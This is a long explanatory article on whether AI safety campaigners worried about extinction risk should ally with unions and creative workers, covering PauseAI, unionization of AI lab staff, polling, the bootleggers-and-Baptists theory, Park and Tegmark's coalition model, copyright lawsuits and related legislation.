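# AI safety strategists' arguments for allying with labor and creative workers

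## Who the prospective allies are and what an alliance could mean

AI safety strategists write about, or organize around, keeping advanced AI from escaping human control and killing or permanently disempowering humanity, a possibility they call extinction risk, or x-risk. Since about 2022, some have argued for allying with labor unions and with creative workers (the illustrators, writers, actors and musicians whose work trains AI models or competes with their output). The two sides might both want restraint, meaning any rule or pressure that slows, limits or halts the building of stronger frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The strictest common form of restraint is a pause.

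AI safety strategists and creative workers have very different reasons for objecting to AI. A strategist who fears extinction wants nobody to build AI that could cause it, however generously its developers treat everyone else, while an illustrator may accept the same AI if its developers ask permission to use her work and pay her.

### The extinction-risk side

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The group wants frontier AI development to stop until developers can prove it safe and the public can keep it under democratic control. PauseAI says its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It later protested at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, and at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. It has operated on only about $600,000 since 2023.

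PauseAI argued on the EA Forum that no pause has happened because policymakers "face no political constituency that cares about existential risk". Its organizers recalled a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but said she could not act without public support. People who accept this explanation have an obvious reason to consider unions as allies, since unions already have members who regularly turn out.

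Until recently, most AI safety advocates held research jobs at AI companies or policy jobs in government, according to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* on the AI news site Transformer. PauseAI US organizes protests instead. Its organizing director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer that the group welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. Its protests have often been very small. Holly Elmore, the group's executive director, has said that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

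Much of the strategic argument takes place on two websites. Eliezer Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009 as a blog about clear reasoning, and it became a main public venue for debate about extinction risk. The EA Forum is the discussion board of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many people post on both. Neither site takes positions, so each post is one person's case, and sometimes a tentative one. An early proposal to unionize AI company staff, for example, opens with a disclaimer of expertise in politics, unions and AI policy. The better arguments are often in the comments. Support for unions can't be assumed on LessWrong, where one participant in a 2026 discussion weakly favored banning them for the same reasons as price-fixing.

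### The workers' side

Unions and creative workers have three main complaints about AI. The plainest is that it replaces workers. *AI Safety Newsletter #70*, from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit best known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, covered plans at Amazon and Meta to cut tens of thousands of jobs while citing productivity gains from AI. The newsletter called the wider trend contested. Creative workers also object that developers trained models on their work without asking or paying. Finally, workers of all kinds fear losing bargaining power, since an employer who can plausibly threaten to replace them with software has less reason to make concessions on pay.

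Unionized workers can negotiate limits on AI into their contracts. *Writers Guild AI Deal Pushes Studios Down New Copyright Path* (Jahner, 2023) reports that the deal ending the Hollywood writers' strike restricted, and in some situations banned, studios' use of AI in material they give to writers. The Culinary Union of Las Vegas won extra severance pay for members who lose their jobs to technology, and a requirement that employers bargain over bringing AI into the workplace. But nearly 90% of the US workforce, some 130 million people, has no union to negotiate such terms, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026).

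The two sides' paths have crossed more often over time:

- **December 2022:** Digital artists staged a mass protest against AI-generated images on ArtStation, a website where they show their portfolios.
- **May to November 2023:** Hollywood's writers and then its actors went on strike, with limits on AI among their demands.
- **2024:** SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, backed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models.
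- **Early 2026:** PauseAI's British supporters marched through London with groups that had other complaints about AI.
- **Early 2026:** Unions and AI safety groups put their names to the same text, the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

### Four things people call an alliance

"Alliance" covers several arrangements that ask very different things of the people in them.

The least demanding form of alliance is to agree in public while giving different reasons, as with the Pro-Human AI Declaration. A union president and an extinction-risk researcher can both sign it without any further contact, and each may interpret it differently.

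Backing the same bill is more demanding, because a bill contains provisions that someone will have to obey. SAG-AFTRA and the AI safety groups that supported SB 1047 had to want the same text to become law, but they did not need to share a philosophy or even meet, and the arrangement could end once the governor had decided.

Marching together, as in London, requires organizers to agree on a date, a route and some slogans, and each group appears in photographs beside the other's placards. Some strategists dislike that association. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that broader anti-AI groups would overwhelm such an alliance with passionate people who misunderstand the situation. He gave the dispute over data centers' water use as an example.

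The most committed form of alliance is funding or adopting the other side's campaign. After the ArtStation protest, some artists began organizing to hire a lobbyist who would press for tighter copyright rules on AI images. If a donor who fears extinction paid for that lobbyist, they would be funding a copyright campaign and betting that it would also slow frontier AI. Unions could also adopt safety demands. A commenter under the EA Forum post *Unions for AI safety?* imagined education unions whose members refuse to spend money on AI products until the makers meet certain safety conditions. Both examples are still ideas, whereas the declaration, the bill and the march all happened.

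So evidence for one kind of alliance does not carry over to another. For example, a union's signature on a declaration is very weak evidence that its members would strike, or pay, for a pause.

### The separate proposal to unionize AI company staff

Strategists have also discussed unions for the people who build frontier AI. Researchers at OpenAI or Google DeepMind could exert pressure by refusing to do the research, while an alliance with illustrators and call center workers would rely on votes, lobbying and turnout at protests.

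*Unions for AI safety?* argues that staff at frontier AI companies have leverage, whatever the executives want, because they would be hard to replace. Unions in other industries often bargain with several competing employers at once. A union with members at every major AI company could likewise demand the same slower schedule from all of them, so that none would lose ground to a rival by giving in, and could back the demand with simultaneous slowdowns or strikes.

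That last feature is the attraction, because people in the industry cite competition as their reason for not slowing down. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers acknowledged that no company could slow down alone under competitive pressure, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

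A union might also protect whistleblowers. Many union contracts allow an employer to dismiss people only for good cause, so a researcher could report a danger without risking their career. A researcher without that protection can quit in protest, as Jacob Coxon, who had researched AI training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, did in September 2026 with a public warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Resigning gets attention, but it ends any leverage the employee had over the company.

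Several EA Forum commenters doubted that staff at AI companies would want restraint. Engineers may enjoy working at the cutting edge, and many own stock that rises with the company's success. Some people left Google for companies like OpenAI because they found Google too slow and cautious. One commenter who had talked with employees at major AI companies got the impression that they worried less about safety than their managers did. A union slightly more cautious than management could still do harm if it were less cautious than policymakers and good at lobbying them.

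*Unions for AI safety?* replies that the relevant question is whether a company would act more cautiously if its managers had to bargain with a union than if they didn't, and that unions have a long record of stopping work over safety. This is only half convincing. As another commenter pointed out, workers usually strike over dangers to themselves, and much less often over harms to outsiders, such as carbon pollution. Extinction would kill the workers too, but that motivates only those who believe in the risk. If most members don't, their union has no particular reason to ask for delay.

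In 2026, more than 1,200 AI workers signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary. This is some evidence against the view that AI workers only want to go faster, although the signers volunteered and are not a representative sample. It doesn't show that staff are more cautious than their bosses, because some bosses supported the statement too. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that his company had helped shape the wording. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

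The nearest thing to a real trial is at Google DeepMind in Britain, where staff voted in May 2026 to unionize. On November 12 two general unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, asked a government arbitration body to trigger a formal ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relayed a report by WIRED. The ballot would cover between 1,000 and 1,200 people, depending on the account. Military work drives the campaign far more than extinction risk does. Organizers want an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. They have also suggested "research strikes", where staff would keep doing minor tasks but quietly withhold the work that improves Google's Gemini models. One employee told Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that people in the United States worry more about AI's existential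 risk and might organize over that, but this is one person's impression of other people's workplaces. The British campaign supports the narrower claim that frontier AI staff will organize against management on a matter of conscience.

**Could staff win?** Critics say that US union membership is low and falling. Members made up 10.0% of wage and salary workers in 2025, about half the 20.1% of 1983, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members Summary* (2026). The decline is clearer over the long run than at present, since the 2024 rate was 9.9%, according to the Bureau's *Union Members* (2025). Membership is lower in the categories closest to AI companies, at 5.9% across the private sector and 1.3% in professional and technical services.

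The law is a further obstacle. US employers must bargain over wages, hours and other terms of employment, but they can largely decide business strategy themselves, and that seems to include whether to train a stronger model. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's management makes a similar argument in London, saying staff may negotiate over holiday pay and hours but have no say over which contracts the company accepts. US law also excludes supervisors from union protection and lets employers permanently replace workers who strike over economic demands. Many researchers hold work visas, and many would forfeit very valuable unvested stock if they left.

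Participants in a 2026 LessWrong discussion pointed out that union contracts elsewhere already address several of the personal risks through strike funds, negotiated severance, cash in place of stock, and stock that keeps vesting during a strike. They also noted that leading a team does not by itself make someone a supervisor, because the legal test depends on powers such as hiring, firing and discipline. The writer who opened the discussion preferred something looser than a union, a contract whose signers would all resign if their employer crossed agreed red lines. A third party could keep the names secret and tell the company only how many had signed. The writer expected that a company would look for ways to continue without technically crossing a line.

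*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, applies the same idea across companies. Each researcher would promise to stop work on AI capabilities for a set number of months if at least a set number of colleagues at every frontier company, including Chinese ones, promised the same. Organizers would publish running totals and reveal names only once the pledge took effect. Visa holders would still be at risk, since those on H-1B visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job.

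Pledges of this sort don't depend on most staff being cautious, because they bind only people who already want restraint and need no majority vote. But they don't increase the number of such people. A commenter also argued that the trailing companies were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long halt would fail unless the trailing companies' staff joined in.

Any version of the alliance may have little time to work. The LessWrong post *AI safety has 12 months left* argues that a threat to leave works only while leaving creates a problem the company can't otherwise solve, and Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, expects staff leverage to end once AI can do AI research by itself. Lovely thinks staff can sway their employers over a Pentagon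 contract but doubts they can dissuade them from building AI that replaces human workers. Staff have struggled to influence even the contracts. Early in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and OpenAI took the contract.

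## The argument that economic grievances can power restraint

If AI companies' own staff can't restrain them, the pressure has to come from outside, and some strategists expect workers in other industries to supply much of it. They usually argue for this in pieces, in interviews, essays and comment threads. Put together, the argument goes:

1. The people whom extinction risk alone moves to act are too few to beat the AI industry.
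2. People whose livelihoods AI threatens are more numerous and better organized, and they will fight harder.
3. Some measures would both protect those people and slow frontier AI.
4. So strategists should ally with them.

Alex McCoy, who leads the advocacy organization Humans First's work with left-wing groups, comes closest to making the full argument. He told Transformer, for its article *The AI safety movement needs normies*, that persuasion alone will never match the industry's money and political influence, and that AI safety needs allied "constituencies who can lend their power together". He would put the worst-affected people at the center of a movement because "those are the people that are going to fight the hardest".

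The claim about numbers comes from an EA Forum commenter, who expected organized labor, whether of the left or the right, to be the natural home for people who lose work to AI. The commenter admitted that unions were weak and that the unemployment rate did not yet show much effect from AI, but argued that the labor movement would always be bigger than a group like PauseAI. Beyond joint campaigns on AI, the commenter suggested that donors could lobby for a stronger National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces the right to organize, and against *Janus*, the Supreme Court ruling that stopped public-sector unions from charging fees to nonmembers. The commenter wondered whether effective altruists would accept anything so political.

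One EA Forum essayist thinks that mobilizing the public probably depends on a "breaking event" that breaks up existing political loyalties, and that job loss from AI is the most likely such event. The essayist wants activists and lobbyists in place before it happens.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest argument that some measures serve both sides. Two of its four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that studies public worry about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that anger over everyday harms can produce rules with a much wider reach. For example, suicides linked to chatbots could lead lawmakers to require safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. They warn that a campaign over everyday harms could stall at shallow measures such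 as age limits on chatbots.

Job loss fits this pattern less well than suicide does. A chatbot that encourages suicide is an unsafe product, and testing is the obvious remedy. But a model can pass every safety test and still replace a company's illustrators.

### How many people extinction risk moves

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, 38% of them "very" concerned. Not all of them were thinking of AI escaping human control, since 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Still, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, which is close to what PauseAI asks for.

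Few voters who think AI will likely drive humanity extinct treat it as a political priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, of whom 27% thought extinction likely. Only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did.

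Two percent of US registered voters is still a few million people, but almost none of them attend protests. Transformer estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people joined a March 2026 protest in San Francisco. Later that year, an EA Forum essayist counted little more than 1,000 pledges to join a march on Washington over extinction risk. The same essayist described a new coalition in Pittsburgh that already included two unions with about 1,000 members each. On the other side, Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI executives and investors, has reported raising more than $75 million, over a hundred times the funding PauseAI has had.

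McCoy is right that the people who act on extinction risk are too few, but this doesn't by itself show that they need workers as allies. They could instead try to organize the millions who already agree with them.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, rejects the idea of a popular movement. He told Transformer that AI safety's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. He also fears that a movement that takes up everyone's complaints would eventually drop extinction risk. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the organized groups that take part will shape the result.

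Transformer supports McCoy's side with a 2025 Seismic poll, which it describes as placing extinction last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group. The test that Trippenbach and colleagues published supports a narrower claim about which messages motivate people to act. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn at random from 18 messages on six themes. In each set, respondents picked the most and least compelling message, judged by how likely it was to make them do something, such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, though they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. People can share a worry without finding messages about it motivating, and the same paper cites polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI.

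This online survey is decent evidence about which message to print on a leaflet, but weaker evidence about what people will do, because respondents give up nothing by picking a message.

### Whether workers will fight harder

Jobs have no clear lead over human control in polls on what government should do about AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten US adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same of protecting the workforce. GZERO Media also reported a multi-country poll in which job displacement and loss of human control were both among the most common fears.

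These surveys and the message test measure different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that wording and answer options changed the numbers considerably, but more Americans felt negative than positive about AI in all five.

A bigger problem for the argument is that most workers aren't worried about losing their own jobs to AI. Nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, according to Semafor's report of a Bentley University and Gallup survey. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), published by Gallup, found that only 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Extinction campaigners have long faced a similar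 difficulty in getting people to see the threat as one that affects them personally.

Even people who fear for their jobs may not protest. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people rarely connected a threat to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Unions exist partly to turn private worries like these into collective demands, but most US workers don't belong to one.

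The Argument's survey offers some support for the "breaking event" idea. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, and the exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two with the most exposure to AI so far. If exposure changed people's minds there, more job losses could increase support for restraint. But voters in the same survey also said they would back a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI did serious economic damage, and a government could provide either without slowing frontier AI development.

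Party politics could also complicate an alliance. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives in 2023 were concerned about AI ending humanity. By 2026 the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. Allying with left-leaning unions might appeal to newly worried liberals but put off conservatives who were already worried.

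### Bootleggers and Baptists

Economists use the term "bootleggers and Baptists" for a pairing in which one side has a moral reason to want a rule and the other a financial one. When Yandle reviewed proposed regulations as a government economist, he was puzzled that people in the affected industries were sometimes afraid he and his colleagues would succeed in getting rid of the costly ones. He tried to explain this in his 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*.

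His example is the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for them because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors one day a week. Lee adds in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to win a ban without the Baptists' moral argument.

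In the proposed alliance, extinction campaigners would be the Baptists and workers the bootleggers. Yandle wrote that labor, like industry, wants regulators to protect it from technological change and from losses that threaten jobs. The label is a little unfair to workers, whose complaints can be moral as well as financial, as when an illustrator objects to a company training on her work without permission.

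In 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used the phrase to attack calls for AI regulation. His Baptists were also extinction campaigners, but his bootleggers were AI executives, who would profit from rules that kept out smaller competitors. Executives would presumably want licenses that only large companies could afford, while workers would want payment or job protection. Extinction campaigners could help pass either kind of rule without stopping the largest companies from building stronger models.

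Yandle warned that the party with money at stake tends to shape the rule, since it is usually well organized and cares about the exact wording. He thought campaigns for such rules worked best when they were tied to a real public concern and the "solution" moved resources to a particular group. The Sunday laws closed the legal bars but did nothing about illegal liquor, so the bootleggers profited only to the extent that people kept drinking.

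According to the theory, such rules also last, which is a good argument for the alliance. Yandle doubted that large-scale deregulation would happen often while both groups supported the rules. Extinction campaigners need restraint that outlasts changes of government and public mood, and a union whose members' jobs depended on a rule would notice any attempt to weaken it. New technology can still undermine a protected arrangement. Yandle's example is AT&T's telephone monopoly, which weakened once microwave and satellite links let callers bypass its wires. AI changes much faster than telephones did, so a rule written around today's models might not protect anyone for long.

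The bootleggers and Baptists in Yandle's theory never had to meet. Each group supported the same law for its own reasons, and that was enough. So the theory gives strategists a reason to back the same bill as a union, but no particular reason to march with the union or fund it.

### Park and Tegmark's model of a divided movement

In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) use a mathematical model to argue for closer unity. They observe that artists, actors and writers who are already losing work to AI get little help from people whose jobs it will threaten later. In the model, a "pro-human movement" wants to restrict AI to uses that assist people instead of replacing them, and an opposing movement wants no such restrictions.

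The movement consists of m separate groups and its opponent of n. They fight a series of battles, one at a time. The movement wins the whole conflict if it gets n victories ahead and loses if it falls m behind. Each side divides its total strength equally among its groups, and the opponent's total is s times the movement's. The odds against the movement in any one battle are then x = sm/n, and its chance of winning overall is

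q = (1 − x^m) / (1 − x^(m+n)),

or q = m/(m+n) when x = 1. If the opponent has ten groups and twice the movement's strength (n = 10, s = 2), the formula gives:

| Groups in the movement (m) | Chance of winning one battle | Chance of winning overall (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 80% |
| 2 | 71% | 84% |
| 5 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 33% | 0.1% |

Division is disastrous here because a movement split ten ways sends only a tenth of its strength into each battle. But two groups do slightly better than one because they can survive one defeat, whereas a single group loses everything if it loses the opening battle. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best when s is large enough, which for n = 10 means above about 2.5. Below that, extinction campaigners and unions would do better to stay separate if they were the only two groups in the movement.

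Unity also has a price. Each member pays a one-time cost c to join, and receives a benefit b in every later period if the movement wins. Members discount the future at a rate r, so a high r means that they care mostly about the present. A member will agree to unite only if

b / (c(e^r − 1)) × (gain in q) ≥ 1.

Suppose five groups are considering a merger into one, which would raise q from 33% to 80%, and that a period is a year. At r = 0.1, a member will pay if winning is worth more than about 0.23c a year to them. At r = 1, it has to be worth about 3.7c. A member who must contribute $1,000 would therefore want a benefit of about $225 a year in the patient case and $3,700 in the impatient one. (One sentence in the paper has the effect of r backward, but the inequality is clear.)

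Park and Tegmark derive five causes of disunity from this condition. One is myopia, which is a high r. Another is naivety: naive members underestimate how much AI will harm them, so b looks small compared with c. Naivety could partly explain the gap between the 80% or so who expect fewer jobs and the 27% who worry about their own, although some of those workers may be right that their jobs are safe. Collaborationists expect to gain from the other side's victory, which makes b negative, so they would refuse to unite even if c were zero. Park and Tegmark put highly paid AI specialists in this category.

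The remaining two causes, defeatism and complacency, are opposite mistakes about s. Defeatists think the opponent is so strong that the movement will lose whether or not it unites, while complacent members think the opponent is so weak that it will win either way. Both groups see almost no gain in q from uniting, so making sacrifices for unity looks pointless to them. Campaigning is awkward because a warning dire enough to overcome complacency may produce defeatism. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and worries mainly about extinction, seems to have the defeatists in mind. He told Transformer that the task is less to persuade people that superintelligence is bad than "that they can make a difference".

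As evidence, Park and Tegmark offer historical cases, such as Napoleon's defeat of a larger force in Italy by fighting its Piedmontese and Austrian parts separately. They also describe Keep America Beautiful, an anti-littering group created by packaging companies, whose advertisements split environmentalists between those who wanted to clean up litter and those who wanted less packaging. These cases show that dividing an opponent can work, but because Park and Tegmark selected them to illustrate that point, they don't show how often divided movements win anyway. Park and Tegmark call their evidence preliminary.

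The model also gives every member a veto, so the members unite only if all of them contribute. Real coalitions can go ahead without a reluctant member, who may then benefit from a victory without contributing. That gives a union or a safety group a reason to hold back even when it is patient and well informed.

For an alliance between workers and extinction campaigners, the most doubtful assumption is that all members want the same victory, a rule against using AI to replace people, even if they value it differently. A company could obey that rule and still train an AI capable of escaping human control. If victory instead meant licensing fees for illustrators, the benefit b might be large for an illustrator and close to zero for someone who fears extinction, in which case the campaigner's condition for contributing would fail at almost any r.

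Park and Tegmark also assume that merging groups does not change their goal. When five groups become one in their model, m falls and nothing else changes. Yandle's theory suggests that the goal would shift toward whatever the members with money at stake wanted. The 80% would then be the chance of achieving a goal the extinction campaigners had not set out to achieve.

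## What unions and artists demand, and whether it would restrain frontier AI

An alliance over policy needs at least some rules that would both protect workers and slow frontier AI. In *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, Barnett (2022) doubted that artists' demands would do both. He published the post on LessWrong the same month as the ArtStation protest, and some of the best replies are in its comments.

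### Barnett's case against the artists' policies

Barnett used the term "neo-luddites" for people who oppose AI because it takes work from humans. He didn't mind strategists telling artists that they too wanted delay, but for a different reason. He worried that the strategists would go on to promote the artists' own policies, reasoning that any delay was "better than nothing". When asked for specifics, he said he wouldn't endorse funding the artists' lobbyist.

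AI developers depend on three main inputs: compute (computing power), data and algorithms. A rule that blocks one leaves the other two free to improve. If the rule later lapses, AI could advance in a sudden jump, a problem known as an overhang. Barnett cared more about how the choice of input to restrict affects the kind of AI people end up with, and some kinds may be easier to control than others.

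If Congress let companies train only on permissively licensed work, such as books whose copyright has expired, talking to the resulting model might feel like talking to someone from over 95 years ago. Alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, might also lose data they need. Quintin Pope, a commenter, added that language models learn human values mainly by imitating what people write, so fewer writers could mean a narrower set of values.

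Barnett also feared that a bad set of rules would be hard to replace. A commenter on the EA Forum countered that a coalition that passes one regulation will find the next one easier to pass. Barnett answered that this holds only for similar regulations, and that if a government hired AI overseers who cared only about employment, replacing them later would be harder than hiring people worried about extinction from the start.

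Several LessWrong commenters thought he was attacking a policy that artists hadn't proposed. One of them, c.trout, had never heard visual artists ask for an absolute ban on training with copyrighted work, only for developers to ask permission, pay, or both. Another, Jsevillamol, suggested judging each policy separately, and rated mandatory labels on AI content as slightly good for safety but was unsure about requiring artists' consent for training. A third, scasper, argued that critics of a rule need to show that it slows alignment research more than it slows risky work, not just that it makes alignment research harder.

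That is the right test, and Barnett doesn't show that a data rule would fail it. But c.trout's defense also weakens the case for the alliance. If artists mainly want payment, their demands are less likely to deprive alignment researchers of data, but also less likely to stop anyone from training a stronger model. Chris_Leong also worried that copyright limits would slow responsible Western projects while less responsible ones elsewhere carried on.

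Vanessa Kosoy argued in a comment that even a strong limit could go wrong. Kosoy guessed that unsafe AI built by brute force, with something like current methods, needs the most data and compute, that safe AI built from sound theory needs less, and that unsafe AI built with equally good algorithms needs the least. A limit set between the first two would block the brute-force route and leave room for the safe one. A stricter limit would allow more time, but if governments then relaxed it gradually, unsafe AI would become possible before safe AI. Artists have no reason to seek the first kind of limit, so they would get it only by luck.

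*Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* makes one exception. If very powerful AI were less than five years away, there might be little left to do except help vaguely friendly groups pass badly designed rules, which would be "desperate, but sensible". The post appeared in December 2022, so those five years end in December 2027. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If that is right, the exception arguably already applied when Barnett wrote it. Other forecasters expect a longer wait. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

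Short timelines give strategists a reason to be less choosy about allies, but also a reason to doubt measures that take effect slowly. A copyright law passed in 2027 could be litigated for years before it changed what any company did.

### Paying for artists' lawsuits

Creative workers can sue under existing law without waiting for Congress. In 2023 an EA Forum contributor who posts as Remmelt proposed that AI safety donors pay for creatives' legal action over training data. Creatives had already filed six class actions in the United States, but nobody had sued in the European Union, where Remmelt thought the law was stronger. Under the proposal, a European case would serve as a template for lawsuits over underpaid data workers, unsafe products and pollution from computing. Remmelt argued that AI companies can lobby to weaken a new safety law but can only defend themselves against a lawsuit.

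Manifund's *facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate ai scaling*, a pitch on a funding website, adds that courts can handle concrete harms more easily than vague future risks. It also suggests that legal funding would encourage cooperation with groups that had become annoyed with the AI safety community. In *Remmelt's Quick takes*, Remmelt (2024) later recommended donating to the Concept Art Association, the artists' group whose lobbying Barnett had declined to endorse.

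One commenter defended the 2023 proposal by comparing it to an environmental group's campaign to stop a new coal plant because of its carbon emissions. Local residents are furious that the plant will ruin their view, and they have noticed that the developer skipped part of the planning process. Moving the plant would satisfy them but wouldn't reduce its emissions. The commenter thought the environmentalists would still be "insane" not to support the residents, since their lawsuit would cost the developer money and delay the project, new sites are hard to find, and the plant might never be built.

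Critics of the proposal had several objections:

- Nuisance lawsuits would alienate sympathetic people inside AI companies and convince them that safety advocates were acting in bad faith.
- A defeat in court can set a precedent that makes later cases harder to win.
- Royalties or a universal basic income might satisfy most of the people suing, and neither reduces extinction risk.
- Appeals could last longer than the time left before dangerous AI.

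Remmelt answered the worry about insiders by saying that years of friendly relations had only helped the companies grow, and that strategists afraid of upsetting company leaders had already conceded that the leaders held the power. On royalties, Remmelt said that creatives want companies to ask for their consent, not just pay them. If enough of them refused, companies would have less data for training, whereas royalties would only make the data more expensive.

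A map that Remmelt shared in March 2025 covered 40 American copyright suits over AI. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports mixed results. In June 2025 two California judges found that AI companies had made fair use of copyrighted work, which needs no permission, though one judge said such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, with final approval in July 2026.

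None of this has visibly slowed frontier AI. Four months after the settlement's final approval, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11. The writer Benjamin Todd put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at an annual rate of $100 billion by July 2026. At that rate, the two companies take in the settlement's $1.5 billion in about five and a half days. Progress might have been faster still without the lawsuits, and a ruling against training itself could cost far more. Suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November.

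The settlement also shows where the coal plant analogy fails. Residents who block a coal plant at least force the developer to find another site, but an AI company can pay the people who sued and keep building.

### What the other demands would restrict

Artists' lawsuits concern data. The other measures that unions have won or supported range from workplace rules to a ban on superintelligence.

| Measure | What it would restrict | Would it slow frontier AI? |
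|---|---|---|
| AI clauses in the 2023 Hollywood contracts | Studios' use of AI in place of writers and actors | No, apart from a few lost sales |
| Joint letter to Congress, 2026 | Employers' use of AI on their workers | No |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Developers of the largest models | Somewhat |
| Opposition to federal preemption, since 2025 | Congress's ability to override state AI laws | Only if states pass strong laws |
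| Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 | Development of superintelligence | Yes, if it became law |
| Data center moratorium, 2026 | New computing capacity | Yes, after a delay |

**Workplace rules.** The Hollywood contracts gave actors control over their digital replicas and a right to payment for them, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Studios can't replace writers with generative AI or make them rewrite AI-generated scripts, since rewriting would generally pay less than original work. Writers can still use AI if the company agrees. These rules benefit members, but a developer can train a stronger model without selling anything to a studio.

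The joint letter to Congress has a similar focus. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) lists the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, alongside the AI safety group Encode. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, signed after the letter went to Congress. The signers warned about discrimination, privacy and workers' economic stability. They asked for a federal minimum standard that states could exceed, but not for any limit on AI training. The safety groups were backing the unions' agenda here, which may have earned some goodwill but did not directly address extinction risk.

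Some union leaders want a share of the AI industry's money. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Senator Mark Kelly's office, quotes the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) in support of a bill that would tax the industry to pay for job training and a stronger safety net. Another supporter, the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, said the country can't leave workers behind "if we want to win the global AI competition". A fund that depends on AI companies' profits could give its beneficiaries a reason to want those companies to grow.

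**Rules for developers.** Under SB 1047, companies that spent more than $100 million training a model would have had to follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down, but they could still have built stronger models. SAG-AFTRA endorsed the bill in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to Understanding AI. The bill offered actors no pay and no control over their likenesses, so the endorsement is decent evidence that a union will sometimes support a safety measure without a financial reason, contrary to what the bootleggers and Baptists theory suggests.

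Bills like SB 1047 are worth passing only if Congress leaves them in force. In 2025 House leaders considered preempting state and local AI laws by blocking their enforcement for ten years. More than 140 organizations, including the AFT and the American Federation of Musicians, objected in a letter published in Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure*. They cited workers' household costs and AI's potential to help people make biological weapons. Preemption had failed several times by the spring of 2026, according to the letter from the Economic Policy Institute and its allies, though President Trump had issued an executive order with a similar aim.

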